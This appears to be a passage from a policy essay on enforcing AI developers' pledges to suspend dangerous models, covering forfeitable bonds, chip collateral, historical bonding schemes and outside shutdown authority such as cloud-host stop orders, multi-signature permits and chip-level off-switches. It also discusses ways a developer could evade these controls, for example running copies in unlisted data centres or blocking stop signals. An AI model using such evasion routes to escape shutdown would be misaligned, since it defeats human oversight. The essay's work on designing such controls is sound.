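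The loss would then fall on the other shareholders, whose stakes would shrink. The executives who decide whether to switch the model off would lose money only if they owned shares, and only in proportion to their holdings. A trust could hold the executives' own shares instead, although these might be worth much less than $20 billion. The share price might also halve when the laboratory publishes its report, and the trust would then have needed twice as many shares to hold the same value. Some of that fall would be harmless, because the laboratory would have less reason to keep running a model that investors consider less valuable.

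The trustee cannot punish the company by canceling newly issued shares, because that would leave the other shareholders with the same stakes they had before the shares were issued, so somebody has to receive them. But a beneficiary that owned part of the developer would profit from the model that the developer should have suspended. It would be better for the trustee to sell the shares gradually and give the beneficiary the cash. Selling them would be hard if the company had not yet gone public, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had done so by early November 2026.

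### Chips as security

Patell and Guest are most hopeful about computing hardware. The United States could house many AI chips in a country over which it had little control and keep using them remotely to train and run models. If the United States broke its commitments, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Unlike cash in escrow, the chips would stay useful to their owner, even if they were left there indefinitely.

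*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for treaties between states, in which a third country or an international institution would run neutral data centers that both sides could inspect. The centers would mainly be used to check whether states were complying with a treaty. But a state that also did its ordinary AI work there would lose some of its computing power if it left the treaty. The paper suggests that rival states could move chips into neutral territory gradually and in lockstep, so that neither took a big risk before the other.

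A $20 billion bond would consist of 500,000 chips, assuming each installed chip costs $40,000. That is about 2.5 percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite as the world total. The chips would draw around 500 megawatts at the power per chip they give for H100s. If replacements took a year to arrive, the loss could exceed the purchase price, so fewer chips might be enough. Seizure would also leave the developer fewer machines on which to run the suspended model. But chips lose value as better ones appear, so the owner would have to keep adding new ones.

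The host country is the biggest worry. Half a million chips would be very valuable to a country with few of its own, and it might accuse the owner of a breach in order to keep them. A rule that the host must destroy forfeited chips would remove most of that temptation. The host might also threaten to shut the facility to win unrelated concessions. Harack and colleagues raise this danger for facilities that check compliance, and suggest spreading those facilities across several countries. Security is another obstacle because the chips would hold the weights of valuable models. As of July 2025, Harack and colleagues knew of no robust public solution to some of the security problems.

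A powerful state might also try to take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest offer a partial answer: the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed a breach. The state would then have to strike its main victim and the host at once, which is harder than striking only one.

### When the developer outgrows its bond

A bond that is large enough today may soon be too small. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in a single quarter, according to Wheatley (2026), *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*. Two quarters of growth at that rate would more than double a company's revenue. If the gain from a breach grew at the same rate, a $20 billion bond would need to be over $40 billion within six months.

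If the bond is tied to revenue, the developer has to add to it as the company grows. Patell and Guest suggest something similar for a state whose economy is expanding. A contract could, for example, set the bond at 40 percent of yearly revenue and treat a missed payment as a breach. It would need to define revenue carefully, because companies often quote a run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026), OpenAI had put its September run rate at $70 billion before lowering it to $50 billion. A 40 percent bond would have been $28 billion on the earlier figure and $20 billion on the later one.

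Audited revenue is more reliable but out of date by the time it appears. Four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is about $67 billion, while its run rate at the end of October was $81 billion. The contract could compensate by setting a higher percentage for a fast-growing company.

If the bond consists of company shares held in trust, its size adjusts automatically as long as the company's value keeps pace with the gain from a breach. The trustee would need protection against the developer issuing so many new shares that the trust's stake became insignificant. For states, Patell and Guest raise the idea of depositing things that powerful AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. That might work for a government that cares about its heritage, but a software company is unlikely to own anything comparable.

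### Returning the bond

A developer that knows when it will get its money back can wait until then and break the pledge the next day. Patell and Guest see the same weakness in any escrow that a state can leave on a fixed date or on reaching a given stage of AI development. Besides housing chips abroad, they suggest returning the deposit only long after some milestone in AI. This would give other countries a limited period of safety in which to negotiate or catch up.

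A custodian could hold a developer's bond until a year after the developer had permanently retired every model the pledge covered, in case evidence of an earlier breach came to light. The pledge should also cover future models. Developers replace their models often, so a bond for a single model might be returned just as a more dangerous successor went on sale.

The bond could tie up money for a very long time. At 5 percent a year, a $20 billion bond would cost $10 billion over ten years. Few developers would accept that without a way to withdraw from the pledge. The contract could allow withdrawal after public notice, with the full bond at risk throughout the notice period. If a regulator dropped a licensing rule because of the pledge and would need two years to bring it back, the notice period should be at least two years. Withdrawal should also be impossible during a suspension, or a developer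 could give notice early and wait for the notice period to end.

The developer also needs protection. In Patell and Guest's model, a state loses its deposit even if its adversary goes to war anyway. A company would be foolish to accept the same terms. The custodian should return the bond if the regulator imposes the licensing rule despite the pledge.

### Who should receive a forfeited bond

Rival developers have a good claim to the money if they suspended their own models while the pledger cheated. They would also watch one another closely and know what to look for, making cheating more likely to be detected. But they would have a strong motive to make false accusations. If a rival would receive the whole $20 billion, an accusation with a 1 percent chance of success would be worth $200 million in expectation. The rival might press the auditor for a quick finding or plant evidence.

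A neutral beneficiary, such as a public fund for pandemic preparedness, would have no commercial interest in hurting the developer, but a charity with a budget of $50 million might want the $20 billion as badly as any competitor. The contract could reduce this temptation by dividing the money among many recipients and choosing them only after the forfeit. Neither the developer nor the auditor should be among them. The custodian could keep rivals watching by paying a modest fixed reward for evidence that proved correct. An accuser could have to pay the costs of an accusation that failed.

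The beneficiary also shouldn't be one of the developer's favorite causes. A developer that already gave $2 billion a year to pandemic research could forfeit $20 billion to the same field, then recover much of its loss by canceling its donations for ten years. If no suitable beneficiary exists, the custodian could destroy a cash bond.

### Investors who cover the loss

Other companies may gain when a developer breaks its pledge. Suppose a cloud company would earn an extra $6 billion if the model kept running. Together, the cloud company and the developer would gain $18 billion from a breach, against an expected forfeit of $12 billion. The cloud company could offer to bear part of the loss, leaving both better off. To deter both, the bond would have to be $18 billion ÷ 0.6 = $30 billion.

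The pledge could prohibit offers to refund a forfeited bond, and major investors and suppliers could sign it too. But they could disguise a refund as a discount on computing or a generous price for new shares, so the ban would be hard to enforce. When setting the size of the bond, it's safer to count what everyone who might pay a refund would gain from a breach. The existing shareholders' gain is already part of the developer's, so it shouldn't be counted again. New investors who pay a fair price for shares aren't refunding anything, because the existing owners give up part of the company in return.

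Government support is harder to account for when sizing a bond. A state that regards a developer as vital to its security might cover almost any loss, and the developer could not afford a bond large enough to prevent this.

### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes AI catastrophe bonds, whose purpose is mostly different from that of forfeitable bonds despite the similar name. They are modeled on the bonds insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity called a special purpose vehicle, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If AI causes a disaster that meets the bond's definition, the money goes toward the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise, they eventually get it back.

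A developer could therefore break a suspension pledge for months without triggering a catastrophe bond, as long as no disaster followed. If a disaster did occur, the investors would lose their money and the developer would be better off for having the cover. On its own, this gives the developer less reason to be careful. To counter this, the proposal would charge developers more if they score badly on an independent index of safety practices. That could encourage better general safety work, but the bonds would be too small to outweigh a $12 billion gain. The article estimates that five leading developers might each pay about $10 million a year at first, which would support total cover of $350 million to $500 million. It suggests the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

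Catastrophe bonds are still a serious option for a different problem, paying for damage that ordinary insurers cannot cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the tools that may be necessary for the most extreme AI risks, along with government support and a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers it covers. Members of the mutual would share the cost of one another's accidents, so they would have a reason to check one another's safety.

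Some of these arrangements would be useful for pledges. A special purpose vehicle could hold a developer's bond in safe assets, separate from the rest of the developer's business, which would matter if the developer went bankrupt. The AI Frontiers article also suggests a two-stage trigger, in which a measurable technical failure moves money into escrow and a court confirms liability before anyone receives it. For a pledge, an auditor's certificate could freeze part of the bond, and the custodian could pay it out only after a court or arbitrator had confirmed the breach. At a 5 percent discount rate, a two-year delay would reduce the present value of a $20 billion penalty to about $18.1 billion, so the bond would need to be about 10 percent larger to compensate, which seems reasonable in exchange for fewer wrongful forfeits.

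Prices could also provide information about risk. The article argues that if investors refused to buy catastrophe bonds at plausible prices, the risk of a disaster might be higher than developers had assumed. Similarly, a bank that issued a letter of credit without collateral would charge more if it doubted that the developer would keep its word and be able to repay, so a regulator could learn from the fee how risky the bank considered the developer.

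In another version of the catastrophe bond, each developer defines its own trigger before selling the bond. Investors would probably demand a higher return if the definition were vague. The theory is that they would also do so if it were too narrow, but a trigger that hardly ever applies should suit them well, because they lose money when it occurs. It would suit a developer making a suspension pledge for the same reason, so someone acting for the people the pledge protects has to agree to the definition. Pledges could still copy the requirement that a developer write down an exact trigger before anyone relies on it.

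### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is only a promise about future profits, so it needs no deposit and is cheap to join. Bova and colleagues point out that a firm gives up little expected revenue if it thinks such profits are unlikely. A bond, by contrast, costs money from the first day. But under the clause, nobody holds the money in the meantime, and a firm owes it if it becomes rich, whether or not it kept any promise about safety. The clause therefore adds no penalty for breaking a suspension pledge. At most, it makes a breach less profitable, because the firm keeps a smaller share of what it might win.

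Forfeitable bonds and Windfall Clauses also need opposite kinds of beneficiary. In Bova and colleagues' model, a Windfall Clause does more for safety the more firms value the chosen causes, and it has no effect if they think the donations are no better than a disaster. The clause should therefore support causes that developers like, while a forfeited bond should go to one the pledger would never have chosen to fund.

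## What bonds and deposits have achieved in other fields

Governments have long made mining and drilling companies set money aside in case they fail to clean up their sites, and economists have tested refundable deposits in laboratory games. Nobody in these cases stood to gain $12 billion by breaking a commitment, but several avoided penalties in ways that an AI developer could copy.

### Refundable deposits in laboratory games

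Economists usually study deposits with a public goods game, in which each player can keep their money or pay some of it into a pot that benefits everyone. Each player does best by paying nothing, but all of them would be better off if everyone paid. Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, proposed adding a stage before the game in which each player decides whether to hand a deposit to a neutral institution. If they all do, the institution later returns the deposits of players who contribute their agreed share and keeps the deposits of those who don't. If anyone declines, it refunds the others and they all play the ordinary game.

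Suppose each unit a player contributes costs that player *a* and is worth *b* to every player, including the contributor, with *a* greater than *b*. A player who agreed to contribute *c* units gains (*a* − *b*)*c* by contributing none, so the deposit has to be larger than that.

In an invented example, four players start with 40 each and agree to contribute 20 each, where *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.4. If they all contribute, each ends with 52. A lone free-rider ends with 64, which is 12 more. Forfeiting a deposit of 13 would leave the free-rider with 51, so contributing would be the better choice.

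This is the condition *qF* ≥ *G* again, for a case where the institution always notices a breach. But a free-rider gains 12 whatever the others do, so the game leaves out the extra temptation a developer faces once its rivals have stopped.

Gerber and Wichardt's paper is theoretical. Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested this kind of deposit on real people. When an agreement took effect only if everyone in the group joined, the groups achieved nearly all of the possible benefit. When it could take effect with only some members, the deposits were far less effective and sometimes disrupted cooperation.

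The likely reason is that everyone would like to be the outsider. With the numbers above, if three players join and contribute, each ends with 44 and the outsider ends with 64. An all-or-nothing rule removes the option of staying out while the others contribute. Bova and colleagues' model of the Windfall Clause uses the same rule. It suits a small group of developers that all know one another. With more developers, or with one that doesn't want a deal, a single refusal would release everyone else.

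Somebody also has to pay for enforcement. In experiments described by McEvoy (2008), members of an agreement could break their commitments and had to finance the enforcement themselves. The groups provided less of the shared good as a result, partly because a stable agreement then needed more members and partly because many members cheated. Provision rose significantly when the experimenters required everyone to join. This gives developers a reason to keep the cost of auditors and custodians low, or to have somebody else pay it.

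A later experiment is more encouraging about small bonds. Cherry and McEvoy (2017), in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, found that deposits helped groups cooperate even when the players were unsure how much the shared good was worth. Deposits too small to deter cheating also helped, and they suggest that paying them helped people coordinate. Many people will cooperate if they expect others to, and a deposit may be enough to reassure them. A small bond might therefore help developers that already want to stop together and mainly fear being the only one to stop. It would do much less to restrain a developer that wants to take its rivals' customers.

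Gerber and Wichardt also suggest that an institution already holding the players' money can require each of them to prove that they contributed, whereas an authority that collects fines afterward usually has to prove that somebody didn't. A custodian could likewise keep a developer's bond unless the developer showed that it had switched its model off. That would raise the chance of collecting after a hidden breach, but a developer can't easily prove that no copy is running anywhere, so an honest one might lose its money. The contract could require proof only for a list of data centers that auditors can inspect, but a developer could still cheat by using unlisted ones.

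### When people write their own promises

Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, let people choose what they promised. In the experiment, 371 participants in Singapore played in groups of three for 18 rounds. Each round, they each chose to produce between 0 and 40 units. Each unit earned 12 points, but a disaster could wipe out a player's earnings for the round. The probability of a disaster was (total group production / 100)², capped at 1. In theory, self-interested players would produce 25.8 units each, with a 60 percent risk of disaster. The group would earn the most if each player produced 19.2 units, with a 33 percent risk.

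After three ordinary rounds, some groups began making pledges. Each participant named a limit for the next three rounds, the group accepted or rejected the set of limits by majority vote, and each participant then decided whether to join. In some groups, those who joined lost 8 points for every unit above their own limit. That penalty was large enough to produce the best outcome if everybody joined and pledged low enough. In some groups, members also rated one another after each round, and the experimenters had a tree planted in the name of the top-rated member.

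| Group | Average production | Joined | Pledged less than they had produced before | Kept within the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 23.5 | | | |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges and penalties | 24.0 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
| Pledges and ratings | 23.5 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges, penalties and ratings | 23.6 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

Penalties made people keep their pledges more often, but the pledges were too weak to reduce production. With penalties and no ratings, the average pledged limit was 26.3 units, more than participants produced. Fewer people joined when they faced penalties, and fewer of those who joined made ambitious pledges, though both drops could be due to chance.

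Del Ponte and colleagues had predicted this from theory, since anyone who expects to pay a penalty can stay out or promise very little. The participants earned about 11 Singapore dollars on average, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a company would act with billions at stake. But a company has at least as much reason to look for an easy promise, and it has lawyers who can help write one. A developer that drafts its own trigger could keep a perfect record by choosing a test that its models will almost certainly pass. People who judge suspension pledges by how often developers keep them would then reward the weakest pledges.

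### Deposits built up in installments

A player in Gerber and Wichardt's game must be able to afford the deposit and the contribution at the same time. In their numerical example, where everyone starts with 40, this limits the agreed contribution to 25. Gerber and Wichardt suggest working toward a larger goal in steps, so that the refund from one step can serve as the deposit for the next. A developer that needs its cash for computing could similarly back a suspension one week at a time. In the earlier $12 billion example, it would need about $1.67 billion at once instead of $20 billion. But it could refuse to post the next week's deposit, a choice the bond was supposed to remove.

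Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026), in *Refundable Deposits*, propose a different kind of installment, in which each payment adds to a growing stake. They start from a known problem with games that last a fixed number of rounds. In the last round, players have no future cooperation to lose, so they cheat. Everyone expects this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before either, and so on back to the first round. In the scheme, players decide after each round whether to pay a little more to an intermediary. They get everything back at the end, unless there has been a breach.

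In the simplest, two-player version, a player who cheats while the other cooperates earns 1, and if both cooperate, each earns a smaller amount *r*. However long the game lasts and however patient the players are, the final stake has to be at least 1 − *r*, the gain from cheating in the last round. If *r* is 0.6, the stake has to be at least 0.4. For most of the standard games that Salizzoni and colleagues checked, two or three rounds were enough to make cooperation possible.

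Installments are cheapest if players pay them as late as possible, but early payments protect better against a player who leaves. Developers would face a harder version of this choice, because a laboratory can report a dangerous finding at any time. A developer that paid $500 million a month would need 40 months to build a $20 billion bond. If the trigger occurred in the third month, only $1.5 billion would be at stake. Installments would suit a series of short, planned suspensions by several developers better than a promise to stop in an emergency.

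The paper also compares two ways the other players can respond when one cheats. If they all stop cooperating, they punish the cheat but lose the shared good themselves. Alternatively, some can keep cooperating, with deposits holding them to it. In a model with eight players and ten rounds, the required deposit rises with the number who keep cooperating, because the cheat still benefits from their contributions. AI developers might therefore not need a rule that lets everyone restart when one of them does. They would need larger bonds, but most of the dangerous systems would stay off.

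Salizzoni and colleagues assume that everyone can see what the others do and that the intermediary stays solvent and follows the refund rule. They acknowledge that commitment is still needed, now from the intermediary.

### Texas drillers and the cost of damage

A small oil company can cause more damage than it can pay for, then go bankrupt and leave others to pay. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. According to the American Economic Association, a 2001 Texas law addressed it by requiring oil and gas producers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. Insurers based premiums on each company's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

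*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) uses Texas administrative data to measure the effects of requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds. Among small firms, environmental outcomes improved substantially and production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. High-cost production also declined, and Boomhower suggests that some of that production may have done more harm than good.

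This is better evidence than a laboratory game because real companies changed how they operated once they had to cover more of the risk in advance. It also supports having a surety or bank back a developer's bond, since an insurer that expects to pay has its own reason to check a company's record.

But Texas required drillers to have the cover. If the scheme had been voluntary, the drillers with the worst records would have had the most to gain by staying out. Careless AI developers would have the same reason to avoid a voluntary suspension pledge. The shift toward larger firms helped the environment only because those firms had better records. Expensive bonds could similarly push AI customers toward the richest developers, which don't necessarily have the safest models. Texas also made companies pay for harm, whereas a suspension bond has to make a developer stop before there is any harm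 to measure.

The size of the bonds matters too. *Fueling Failure*, a report by the campaign group Public Citizen on the largest oil and gas bankruptcies of 2018 to 2020, found that the drillers had bought only $281 million in bonds, although they had estimated their own environmental liabilities at $1.6 billion. Based on outside data, cleaning up their wells could cost as much as $10.3 billion, in which case the bonds would have covered less than 3 percent.

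Texas bases its well bonds on how many wells a company has, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. The article describes a wave of abandoned wells after 31 companies went bankrupt in one year. The number of wells is easy to check but is a poor guide to the cost of plugging them. A bond set at a share of a developer's revenue has a similar weakness, because the gain from running a dangerous model for another 12 weeks may grow much faster than revenue.

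### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

Coal companies in the United States have to restore the land they mine, and federal law makes them provide a financial guarantee in case they don't. *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report from the federal government's audit office (GAO), explains that the law lets some companies base this guarantee on their own finances, without providing collateral or paying another company to guarantee the money. This arrangement, called self-bonding, resembles a developer promising to pay $20 billion later if it breaks its pledge.

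Between August 2015 and April 2016, the three largest coal companies in the United States, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, filed for bankruptcy. *Now is the time to end self bonding*, a report by the campaign group WORC, puts their self-bonds at $2.3 billion. Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines’ Self-Bonding* (2016) puts them at roughly $3.6 billion, based on securities filings. By either figure, regulators held billions of dollars in promises from companies that could no longer pay all their debts.

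Slides published by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy compare what the companies owed for cleanup in Wyoming with what they promised the state.

| Company | Cleanup liabilities | Amount promised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | $411 million | $67 million | 16% |
| Arch | $486 million | $75 million | 15% |
| Peabody | $790 million | $127 million | 16% |

While Arch went through bankruptcy, Wyoming would get at most $75 million in place of the company's full guarantee, according to NRDC's *Bankruptcies in Coal Country put Self-Bonding in Spotlight*. In West Virginia, Alpha gave a guarantee of $39 million. Only $15 million of that was a bank letter of credit, International Business Times reports. The other $24 million was a right to be paid before most other creditors, which is worth something only if the bankrupt company has money left.

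The states' rules should have caught the problem earlier, since they required a company to be in good financial health to self-bond. But a parent company could submit a subsidiary's accounts instead of its own, a practice the federal regulator had said in February 2015 was legal. Audubon's *Here’s the Ugly Mess Coal’s Decline Could Leave Behind* reports that Arch itself had not met the requirements since 2012, yet still qualified in Wyoming as it entered bankruptcy. Alpha filed for bankruptcy before its deadline to replace its self-bonds.

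Mining Technology, describing GAO's findings, reports that some regulators also did not want to press struggling companies for better financial security because the cost might make the companies' finances worse. A regulator could easily face the same dilemma with an AI developer that hospitals and banks depended on. The developer should therefore put up the money when it signs the pledge, while it can still afford to. The contract should also bind the parent company, or the developer could move its valuable models out of the subsidiary that made the pledge.

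The public may not have had to pay for all of the cleanup. Mining Technology notes that the biggest of the bankrupt companies recovered within about two years, and a lawyer for West Virginia denied that taxpayers would have to clean up Alpha's mines. GAO still recommended ending self-bonding, according to Environmental Protection's *GAO Recommends Eliminating Coal Mine Operators' Self-Bonding* (2018).

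A Sierra Club campaigner told International Business Times that self-bonding dated from a time when nobody could imagine demand falling across the whole coal industry. A surety that backed several AI developers could face the same problem. If a laboratory found a dangerous ability in one model, investors might worry about similar models, and several developers could lose much of their value in the same week.

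Coal bonds have two advantages over a bond for a suspension pledge. Inspectors can visit a mine and see whether the company has restored it, and a state that collects even a sixth of the cleanup cost can pay to restore part of the land. The custodian of a developer's bond can't use the money to switch off the model, so if the bond is too small to change the developer's decision, the public may get no suspension.

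### Sustainability-linked bonds and Enel

A sustainability-linked bond is a loan from investors, and its interest rate rises if the borrower misses a target, such as a cut in emissions by a certain year. The "bond" is the loan itself, and the extra interest is the penalty. Companies choose to issue these bonds and propose their own targets, and in both respects the bonds are closer to an AI suspension pledge than coal bonds are.

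The borrower can keep the penalty small without breaking any rule. It can choose a target that it expects to reach anyway, as many of Del Ponte's participants did, or it can set a late date for the test. Suppose a company borrows €1 billion for ten years and will pay an extra 0.25 percentage points if it misses its target. A miss costs €17.5 million over the remaining seven years if the test comes after three years, but only €5 million if it comes after eight. A company that can repay the loan early may also avoid some of that cost if it can borrow elsewhere on similar terms.

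A developer could use the same methods by scheduling its model's test for just before it planned to retire the model, or by keeping the right to withdraw its bond as soon as a test looked likely to go badly.

The Italian power company Enel promised to cut its direct emissions to 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour by 2023 but reported about 160, so the interest rate on the bonds tied to this target rose by 0.25 percentage points. Enel blamed the energy crisis, during which the Italian government had called for more electricity from coal. But the increase depended only on the emissions figure, so investors did not have to prove bad faith or persuade a court that the company could have done better.

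A suspension bond could be just as simple, at least where the parties can agree on a number. But Enel still missed its target and paid the penalty, which was tiny by the standards of an AI developer. An extra 0.25 percentage points of interest on $20 billion of debt would cost $50 million a year. A developer that gained $12 billion by ignoring its pledge could pay that for 240 years before the penalty used up the gain.

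Investors in these loans receive more money when the borrower misses its target, so, unlike investors in a catastrophe bond, they have some reason to want a demanding one. This favors letting someone who would gain from a forfeit help write a suspension pledge, although that person shouldn't decide whether the developer has broken it. The pledge would also need a trigger that outsiders can check. An auditor can compare a power company's emissions with its fuel records, but the best evidence that a developer is secretly running a suspended model may be in the developer's own logs.

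## Shutdown authority placed with an outside party

A bond can make it expensive to run a suspended model, but the custodian of the money cannot switch the model off. An outside party with that power could stop the model no matter how much the developer would gain by running it. Before the trigger occurs, the developer has to give that party control of something the model cannot run without.

### What has to stop

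A deployed model runs only if someone loads its weights onto servers with AI chips, and customers need accounts to send it requests. Some models work as agents, carrying out tasks through tools such as email, web browsers and databases. An agent also needs a separate program that passes its instructions to the tools, and that program needs credentials, the passwords and digital keys for each account it uses.

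*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, the connections to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different organizations usually control them, and halting one can leave work running at the others. The table adapts the list to a suspension pledge.

| What stops | Who usually controls it | What may continue | How an outsider could gain control |
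|---|---|---|---|
| Customer access | The developer | Use by the developer's own staff | A gateway that admits requests only with the outsider's permission |
| Credentials | The customer that deploys the agent | Attempts to do the task with another tool | An agreement with the companies that issue the credentials |
| Serving machines | A cloud company or the developer | Copies on other machines, and instructions already sent | A contract with the cloud company |
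| Weights | The developer | Copies already loaded on a machine | Custody of the key that decrypts the weights |
| AI chips | The chip maker or a regulator | Models on chips without the control | A license that the outsider has to keep renewing |
| Power | A utility or data center | Work at other sites | An order to the utility, which would also cut off everyone else in the building |

None of these stops can recall an email an agent has sent or a payment it has made. The number of stops an outsider needs depends on the danger. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, stopping the model from answering is enough. If an agent has broken into other companies' computers, someone also has to revoke the credentials it was using there.

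A cooperative developer can cut off its customers quickly. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government had legal authority over Anthropic but did not control the machines running the models. An outside party that expects the developer to resist needs a way to stop the model without the developer's help.

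### A cloud host with a duty to suspend

Developers often rent machines from cloud companies, which can already turn customers off. A pledge could use that ability as follows:

1. The developer, the host and a trigger holder sign a contract that lists every account and machine running the model. The developer agrees not to sue the host for obeying a valid order.
2. The trigger holder sends the host a signed order to suspend the model.
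3. The host checks the signature, blocks any transfer of the weights and stops accepting new customers' requests.
4. At the deadline, the host shuts down the listed machines. It keeps an encrypted copy of the weights and the logs, so that the developer can resume later and investigators can see what happened.
5. The machines stay off until the trigger holder signs a release.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware and rates control by cloud companies as deployable now. These companies already suspend accounts and limit the chips a customer can use. But a customer can move to a host in a less regulated country, and the control does not cover machines that the developer owns.

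The contract has to require the host to suspend the model. If it only permits suspension, the decision stays with a company that earns money from the model. In the earlier bond example, the cloud company would gain $6 billion if the model kept running. A host with that incentive should face its own penalty for ignoring a valid order.

A host can see which customer is using a machine, but it may not know which model is running there. If the developer runs ten models from one account, the host might have to suspend all ten to stop one. The developer should therefore keep the pledged model in a separate account, and an auditor should check that it does.

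### Dividing the power among several holders

A developer may not want one outsider to be able to shut down its main product, and the public may not want one outsider to be able to block a shutdown. The developer can instead give signing keys to *n* holders and have the host act only when *k* of them sign the same order.

Suppose three of five holders must agree to stop the model. If three refuse, the stop is blocked because only two possible signatures remain. Three colluding holders can also force a needless stop. More generally, if *k* of *n* holders must agree, *k* can force a stop and *n* − *k* + 1 can block one. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so for a fixed number of holders, raising *k* makes a needless stop harder to force but a necessary stop easier to block.

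The probabilities below are invented. They assume each holder votes independently, with a 90 percent chance of voting to stop if the trigger has occurred and a 5 percent chance if it has not.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that block a stop | Colluders who can force one | Chance of a stop after a real trigger | Chance of a needless stop per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 | Over 99.9% | 22.6% |
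| 2 of 5 | 4 | 2 | Over 99.9% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 59.0% | Under 0.001% |

If holders judged independently and voted once a week, a three-of-five rule would cause a needless stop only about once in 17 years. But real holders would often make the same mistake together, because they would read the same laboratory report and hear from the same lobbyists. If three of them depended on one government for their funding, that government could in effect control the switch.

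Several researchers have proposed a similar arrangement for training, in which a large run could begin only after every required party had signed. Ansari calls this speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and its designers have not settled who would choose the signatories, how to manage the keys, or what happens if a signatory does not respond. A stop order to a cloud host is technically much simpler because the host can check signatures with ordinary software and needs no new chips, but it still needs a rule for key holders who do not respond.

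### Renewal-based authorization

When three of five holders must order a stop, a holder who is ill, offline or too frightened to act has the same effect as one who refuses. Under renewal-based authorization, a holder's failure to act counts toward stopping instead. The holders keep signing short permits, and the model may run only while it has a current one. If each permit needs three of the five signatures, the model must stop when its permit expires unless three holders have signed a new one.

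| Holders who are silent | Three must sign to stop the model | Three must sign to keep it running |
|---|---|---|
| None | It runs unless three order a stop | It stops if three decline to renew |
| Two | It runs unless all three others order a stop | It stops if any one of the others declines |
| Three | Nobody can stop it | Nobody can keep it running |

Requiring a chip's permit to be renewed also works against a developer that ignores messages. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip, so the owner can block a signal to stop. The owner gains nothing by blocking a permit, because the chip stops without one. The paper concludes that refusing to renew is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely.

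Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how a chip could enforce this. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks would each control a simple but essential part of the chip's work:

1. A security block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on.
2. It generates a random number and sends it to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that number, so the owner cannot reuse an old license.
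4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. At zero, the block halts the part of the chip it controls.

To get around the lock, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

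If a pledge gives the developer 72 hours to stop, a week-long permit signed just before the laboratory's report would let the model run four days too long. With a one-hour permit, the model would stop promptly, but a brief network failure would also stop it. Petrie suggests permits lasting days, to give the parties time to restore contact by satellite or deliver licenses on storage devices.

Petrie's blocks count operations instead of hours, which further complicates a pledge with a deadline. A chip with one day's allowance at full speed could run for ten days at a tenth of the speed. The authorizer would control how much work the developer could still do, but not exactly when the work ended.

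Perez sees renewal as a partial answer to developers judging their own systems, though its value depends on who decides whether to renew and what evidence they have. The decision could become a formality. Holders who have signed 500 permits in a row may let a program sign the next one, and if that program signs everything, the public is no better protected than it would be without permits.

### Rules enforced by the chips

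Petrie and colleagues propose a more flexible system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). Each AI chip would sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor, that would monitor everything entering and leaving the chip. It could check how people were using the chip and block operations that broke a set of rules. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the system would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

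Most of the uses Petrie and colleagues discuss concern training, but some would apply to deployed models. Under what they call controlled deployment, a model could leave the chips that trained it only in encrypted form, and only approved FlexHEG chips could decrypt and run it. An outsider could then control later copies of the model as well as the original.

FlexHEG would also let the owner of a chip bind it to a set of rules for a fixed period, during which nobody, including the owner, could revoke them. The chip could prove to other parties that the commitment was in place, so rivals could make matching ones. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each party also promise to renew well before its commitment expires. If one party failed to renew on time, the others would have some warning while the old rules still applied.

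Giving outside parties control over a developer's chips for a fixed term would address the weakness in Anthropic's pause commitment, which the company could rewrite whenever its board agreed. Suppose a developer commits its chips for two years to running a model only with a permit from three of five outside parties. A new chief executive could not cancel that requirement in the first year. If renewal were due six months before expiry, rivals and regulators would have that long to respond to a decision not to renew.

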